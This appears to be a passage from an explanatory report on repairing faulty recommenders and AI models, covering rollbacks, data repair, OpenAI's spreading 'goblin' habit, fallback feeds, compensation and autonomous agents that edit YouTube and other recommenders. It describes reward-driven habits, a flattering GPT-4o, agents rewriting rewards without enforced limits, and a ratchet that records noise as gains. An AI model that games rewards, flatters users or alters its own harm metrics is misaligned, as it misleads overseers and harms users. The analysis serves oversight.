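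People's own choices can also preserve the effects, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. Someone who followed 20 accounts that post fights during the fault will still see fights in a purely chronological feed. Creators who noticed that fights were doing well may have filmed more of them.

Restoring an old version can cause new faults if other components have come to depend on the new one. Suppose the new model scores the risk of each video from 0 to 100, while the old one used a scale from 0 to 1. If another team has since set a filter to block everything above 80, the filter will block nothing once the old model returns. When a service changes, Meta's checker reduces this risk by also running the checks of other services that past data link to it. Engineers may also find that the old version had a milder form of the same fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

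### Repairing the training data

To remove bad records, the operator needs to know which version of the software served each request. It can then exclude the records the faulty version produced and recalculate any totals that included them, such as a video's view count. Excluding all records from the affected users would be simpler, but if those users all speak one language, the next model may serve speakers of that language worse.

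Deleting records doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The operator has to take a copy of the model saved before the fault began and retrain it on clean data. Engineers save such copies mainly to resume training after a crash. *DECK* (Gao, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves industrial recommender models 12 times as often with a negligible effect on training speed. Saving every hour instead of every 12 hours reduces the good training lost by going back from six hours to half an hour on average. Frequent copies don't help if the operator soon deletes them, because repairing a fault that began five months ago requires a copy at least that old and all the logs since then.

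Retraining on the latest data can make matters worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that the data change that prompts retraining may also corrupt the new model. Testing the new model on live users is also harder, because the data keep changing during the test.

#### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mostly harmless fault that spread from one model to later ones. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In training it, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions was about 78 times that of other answers.

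Goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI explains that developers can spread such a habit by reusing a model's answers as examples in later training, and it found many goblins and gremlins among the examples used to train GPT-5.5. In March 2026 it withdrew Nerdy. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures, though the model still has the habit.

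Mentions of goblins were relatively easy to filter because a filter can search for the word. Even so, OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. No list of words would find the examples that train a model to flatter people or to reassure someone who needs a doctor.

### Falling back to a simpler feed

If no earlier version is safe, an operator can switch to a feed that doesn't use the faulty model, such as a chronological feed or a list of popular videos that reviewers have checked. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. An assistant's operator can switch off memory or return to an older model.

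Gauthier and colleagues note that people used Facebook and Instagram less in the study that removed the algorithm, so an operator has a commercial reason to delay switching to a simpler feed. A simpler feed also isn't always safer. Ranking by popularity can show everyone the same harmful viral video, and a chronological feed may skip the step that moves harmful posts down.

TikTok's American users may have seen a fallback feed in January 2026, days after a new company took over the US service. A power cut at an Oracle data centre caused what TikTok called a "cascading systems failure". The failure stopped millions of Americans from posting videos, opening their feeds or seeing up-to-date figures, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok US Blames Power Outage for Glitches After Landmark Deal* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the main feed stopped updating for some users, and that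 Oracle blamed a winter storm for the power cut.

Users also complained that generic videos were filling their normally personalised feeds. Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) noted that TikTok's statement did not directly address this. TikTok may have switched to a generic feed on purpose, or its software may have failed to load people's histories. In either case, viewers had no explanation for the change.

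### Notice and compensation

TikTok told creators that a display error might make their views and earnings seem to be missing. Such a notice is easy to write because each creator has a figure to check. Notices about harmful recommendations or answers tend to be much vaguer. Meta apologised publicly for the violent Reels, and Anthropic posted updates about Claude's bugs, but neither company appears to have told individual users that they were affected. Outside pressure can improve the explanations. The programmer Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o rollback as "relatively thin", then welcomed the detailed one that followed.

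Notifying the right people is especially hard when the operator knows the harm only as a rate. Suppose a fault reaches 100 million users and raises the share who suffer some harm from 0.07% to 0.09%. About 90,000 of them are harmed, but 70,000 would have been harmed anyway. The data doesn't show which 20,000 cases the fault caused. Notifying everyone would mean sending 5,000 messages for each person the fault harmed.

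Compensation has the same problem. The fault caused 20,000 of the 90,000 cases of harm, so the chance that it caused any particular person's harm is 22%. Civil courts commonly ask whether a cause is more likely than not, and on this evidence alone all 90,000 claims would fail, although 20,000 are justified. If the fault had more than doubled the rate of harm, all the claims would succeed, including those of people who would have been harmed anyway. Paying each of the 90,000 people 22% of their loss would make the total right, but would give too little to the people harmed by the fault and too much to the rest.

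Operators can do better by notifying people according to what they saw. Their logs can show who received 50 or more videos about self-harm during the fault, though they may not show who became ill. The message needs care, because it reveals something sensitive to anyone who shares the phone. Operators could also use the logs to undo some of the damage without sending a message, for example by resetting the interests they inferred during the fault. They could also show people a job advert they missed, if the job is still open. Meta's penalty in the housing case went to the government and did nothing for people who had missed an advert for a home.

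### AI agents that change the recommender

Operators must now correct systems that change faster, partly because AI agents have begun to do the engineering. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe agents that improve the software for ranking videos on YouTube. One agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, runs every five minutes to propose code changes, train candidate models or score them on past data. Once a day, a second agent ranks the candidates, tests the best ones on real users and stops testing those that fall behind. Together they run roughly a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

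Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results of the live tests, but they don't have to approve each test before it reaches users. The second agent's instructions include limits, such as not letting a metric rise by more than 1%, but the paper doesn't describe any separate software that enforces them.

The agents also rewrite the reward, which defines the ranking model's objective. In one case they added a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site. This raised one unnamed metric by 0.05% across YouTube and another by 0.17% in the part of YouTube they were working on. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as long-term satisfaction, but one of the measures they use to choose between rewards is how well a model predicts long watches. A reward that favoured upsetting videos people find hard to stop watching could score well on that measure.

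#### Approvals at other companies

The Chinese company NetEase leaves more decisions to people. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents that completed 1,586 offline evaluations for the company's gaming community app. Engineers choose which candidates go into A/B tests, and full release is decided at a review meeting. In *MLE Agents* (2026), which reports a 0.23% rise in search volume, people are likewise responsible for the objective, the final check of the model and the live experiment.

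Kuaishou gives its agents more freedom. *AgentX* (2026) reports that the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for release in three weeks. They can alter only approved settings, and each change must spend a minimum time with a small group before it reaches full traffic. But a change that moderately worsens a guardrail metric can go ahead after an exception review if its benefits are large enough, which defeats much of the purpose of a guardrail. NetEase's rule is stricter, at least as written, because no gain on the main score can make up for breaking a limit.

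Zhang and colleagues also describe a "KEEP ratchet", through which agents can accumulate improvements that aren't real. When a candidate scores well enough in a single offline run, the system adopts it as the baseline for later experiments. Suppose 1,000 changes have no effect, and noise alone lifts one in twenty above the threshold. The system will record about 50 of them as improvements. Requiring a second, independent run would cut that to two or three. NetEase's system kept 3.8% of candidates for one feed and 5.0% for another, but how many of these passed by chance can't be determined from its records. Because people control live tests and releases at NetEase, the immediate harm is mostly wasted effort.

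#### What faster change requires of monitoring

A hundred experiments a week need far more safety data than ten. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10% rise in a harm that affects 0.07% of users takes 2.3 million people per group, so a hundred tests with one shared control group would need about 232 million. YouTube has enough users, but most services don't. The tests would still miss one in five such rises. If five changes a week each caused a rise of that size, an average of one a week would get past the guardrail.

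The agents must neither optimise nor edit the measures of harm. Otherwise a change to the reward could make the feed worse while improving its scores, much as the flattering version of GPT-4o got better user ratings. Keeping a holdout group of users who get none of the agents' changes also becomes more important, because small harms accumulate faster when changes come faster.

Requiring agents to explain their changes in advance can make it easier to find the causes of the results. In AgentX, each proposed change to a model must come with an explanation of how it should work and which signals would confirm this. In one experiment the offline score rose slightly, but the signals showed that the new component was in practice switched off, so the system did not count the rise as a gain. After a one-line correction, the rise was about seven times as large.

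Reversing a change becomes harder as later changes accumulate. Suppose an operator releases two of the agents' changes a week and learns after ten weeks that the first was harmful. Going back to the version before it would undo 19 others, some of which may be safety improvements. A separate off switch for each change would let engineers remove only the harmful one, but the agents developed the other 19 with that change in place, and nobody has tested them without it.
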